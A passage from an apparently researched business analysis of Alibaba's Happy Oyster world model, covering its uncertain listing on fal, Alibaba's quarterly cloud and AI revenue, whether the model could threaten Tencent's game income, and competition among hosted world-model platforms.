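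By early December, the model's address on fal led to fal's *World Model Accelerator* page, which advertises a service for companies that want to run world models and does not mention Happy Oyster or a withdrawal. fal may have removed the listing, or it may have redirected the address when it reorganised its website. Neither company appears to have announced the model's withdrawal, so its status on the platform is uncertain.

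Other details suggest that fal had not finished preparing the service for heavy use. Its documentation describes the code that tracks live sessions as "temporary" and "single-runner", meaning it runs as one server process. That is enough for demonstrations, but a game with thousands of simultaneous players would need a system that spreads sessions over many servers.

### Alibaba's cloud and AI revenue

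Alibaba's cloud business has grown much faster since the launch. The figures below come from Alibaba's May and August announcements and, for the September quarter, from 程 and EconoTimes' *Alibaba Cloud Revenue Jumps 53% as Spending Deepens Cash Outflow* (2026). From the June quarter on, the cloud figures include T-Head, Alibaba's chip design company.

| Quarter of 2026 | Cloud revenue (RMB billion) | Change on a year earlier | Change in sales to outside customers | Revenue from AI products (RMB billion) | Availability of Happy Oyster |
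|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 41.6 | +38% | +40% | 9.0 | Not yet announced |
| April to June | 48.4 | +45% | +45% | 12.4 | Early access, then open registration from 17 June |
| July to September | 61.0 | +53% | +64% | 17.9 | Limited test for developers from 19 July |

Revenue from AI products doubled in six months and rose from 22% of cloud revenue to 29%. Sales to outside customers grew much faster than the 38% a year that Alibaba needs to reach its target of US$100 billion. Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth* (2026) reports that recurring revenue from outside customers, which excludes computing equipment, rose even faster, by 67%, so the September figure does not depend on one-off equipment sales.

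Happy Oyster did not start this acceleration. Growth in sales to outside customers had already risen from 29% to 35% and then 40% in the three quarters before the announcement. In the June quarter, revenue from AI products rose 38% on the previous quarter, but none of that growth can have come from selling Happy Oyster to developers, because they could not yet use it through Model Studio.

The September quarter is harder to interpret because the developer test was running for most of it. One per cent of Alibaba's AI revenue that quarter was about RMB179 million. If Happy Oyster had cost RMB0.45 a second, the price of Happy Horse at 480p, customers would have had to buy about 111,000 hours of video to reach that sum. That is 1,500 hours a day over the 74 days from the start of the test to the end of September, or 3,000 people each playing for half an hour a day.

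A popular app could attract 3,000 players a day, while a product used only in small trials would attract far fewer. The published total is compatible with either, because a 1% difference would be too small to notice when the total rose 45% from the previous quarter.

### Why the totals cannot settle the claim about Tencent

Alibaba's cloud revenue in the September quarter was slightly above RMB60.4 billion, Tencent's average quarterly revenue from games in 2025. At the end of 2025, it had been well below that level. The two companies were mostly selling different things to different customers, such as computing power to banks and *Honour of Kings* to players, so Alibaba's cloud growth did not mean it was taking game revenue from Tencent.

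Kuaishou's video service Kling gives a better sense of scale. Early in 2026 it was earning at a rate of US$240 million a year, which would be an excellent result for Happy Oyster. At that rate, Happy Oyster would bring in about 2% of Alibaba's AI revenue in the September quarter. If all of that money would otherwise have been spent on Tencent's games, Tencent's annual loss would equal about 0.7% of its 2025 games revenue.

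A loss of that size would be very hard to find in Tencent's accounts, because a publisher's income changes from quarter to quarter with new hits, holidays, delayed licences, exchange rates and other factors. Tencent's domestic games were still growing in the first quarter of 2026, but that quarter ended before the launch, so it provides a baseline but no evidence of Happy Oyster's effect.

Even a sharp fall in Tencent's games revenue after April would not show that Alibaba had caused it. An analyst would need to know which players had left, which products they used instead and whether those products were made with Happy Oyster. Cheaper tools could also threaten Tencent indirectly by helping small studios compete with it, but that would take even longer to appear, because a studio that began experimenting in July might not release its game for a year or more.

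Alibaba's own entertainment businesses provide little help. In its August announcement, Alibaba groups Lingxi Games and the film group Hujing under "All others", together with health, maps and other businesses. That segment went from a profit of RMB0.7 billion to a loss of RMB3.3 billion in a year, mainly because of spending on technology. Alibaba also wrote off RMB4.5 billion of goodwill (the amount a buyer pays for a company above the value of its separate assets) on unnamed businesses in the segment.

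### Where Alibaba put its money and attention

World models became less prominent in what Alibaba told investors. In May, chief executive Eddie Wu named the launch of "video generation and world models" among the quarter's achievements, and the company said it was introducing Happy Oyster and Happy Horse commercially "in phases". In August, Wu listed recent language, coding, video, audio, image and music models. By November, according to 程, the company was concentrating on foundation models while improving its video, speech, image and music models.

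The August list is the strongest evidence, because Alibaba had released version 1.0 of Happy Oyster in June and opened the developer test in July, so the product was recent enough to appear. "Video" could include it, though, and a summary for investors naturally gives most space to products with larger sales. The lists show that Alibaba no longer chose to highlight world models, but not that it had abandoned them.

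Alibaba continued to develop tools for people who make entertainment, with later models including Wan3.0 and the music generator Happy Shrimp. But in August it described Qwen3.8-Max at greater length than any other model. This is a foundation model with 2.4 trillion parameters, which Alibaba said had improved at coding, office work, research and long tasks. The same announcement promotes QwenWork, an AI agent for companies. Alibaba's capital spending rose 75% to RMB67.7 billion in the June quarter, and the company gave expected demand for agents as one reason.

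By then, Alibaba had moved its model laboratories, the Qwen app and QwenWork into a new reporting segment called AI Labs and Applications. Token Hub, the business group that built Happy Oyster, is not a reported segment. Happy Oyster's development costs probably fall under AI Labs and Applications. Sales through Model Studio may appear under cloud, where Alibaba described the platform in May. If so, no single line in the accounts would show whether the product was making or losing money.

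In the June quarter, the new segment had revenue of RMB3.3 billion and an adjusted loss of RMB13.9 billion, more than four times its loss a year earlier. The cloud segment's profit of RMB5.6 billion covered less than half of the new segment's June-quarter loss. Revenue from AI Labs and Applications rose 51% from a year earlier to RMB4.4 billion in the September quarter, according to the Chinese newspaper Securities Times.

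Alibaba attributed the larger loss to investment in AI and to the cost of inference for the Qwen app. Inference is the computing a model does each time someone uses it, and its cost matters even more for streamed video such as Happy Oyster's. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close its video generator Sora, which shows that even a leading AI company may stop running a well-known video service.

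Alibaba could afford to subsidise a small product for some time, but it had reasons to be selective. Group adjusted net profit almost doubled to RMB19.9 billion in the September quarter but fell short of the RMB26.6 billion forecast reported by Securities Times. EconoTimes reports that capital spending rose another 60% from a year earlier and that more cash left the business than came in. Spending on an AI agent that companies already pay for is easier to justify in those conditions than spending on a world model without a public price.

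### Competition to reach developers

Lao Guo's Learning Space thought Alibaba had an opportunity in China. The blogger named three rivals in real-time generation (Google DeepMind's Genie 3, World Labs and the start-up Decart) and argued that most such companies worked in English first, focused on research and were slow to turn it into products. The blogger said Alibaba could release an early version, learn from its users and give Chinese creators something they could use immediately.

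Alibaba did roughly that between April and July. The argument is weaker on competition because the blogger's list leaves out Tencent, the most important Chinese rival. Tencent already had its own real-time world model and had released HY-World 2.0 to studios, so being Chinese and quick to release products did not distinguish Alibaba.

fal's new service could make it easier for other companies to compete with Happy Oyster outside China. fal called Happy Oyster the first playable world model on its platform, but in December it was inviting other developers to bring theirs. fal offers to run a model on one to about 1,000 chips, deliver the video to users, and help sell the model to large companies in return for a share of the revenue. A small laboratory with a good world model would no longer need a cloud business like Alibaba's to reach customers.

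fal also advertises a delay of under 50 milliseconds. Its chart puts half of all frames at 36 milliseconds or less and 99% at 48 or less. If those figures include the time a model takes to generate each frame, they would be fast enough for many action games. If they cover only delivery, a slow model would still feel slow. They probably do not apply to Happy Oyster in either case, because its video came directly from the model's own engine.

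Switching between models on such a platform would take a studio some work, since each may accept different commands and retain different details of a scene. But the studio could compare their prices and delays before committing to one. Happy Oyster would then have to compete on the quality of its worlds and the cost of an hour's play.
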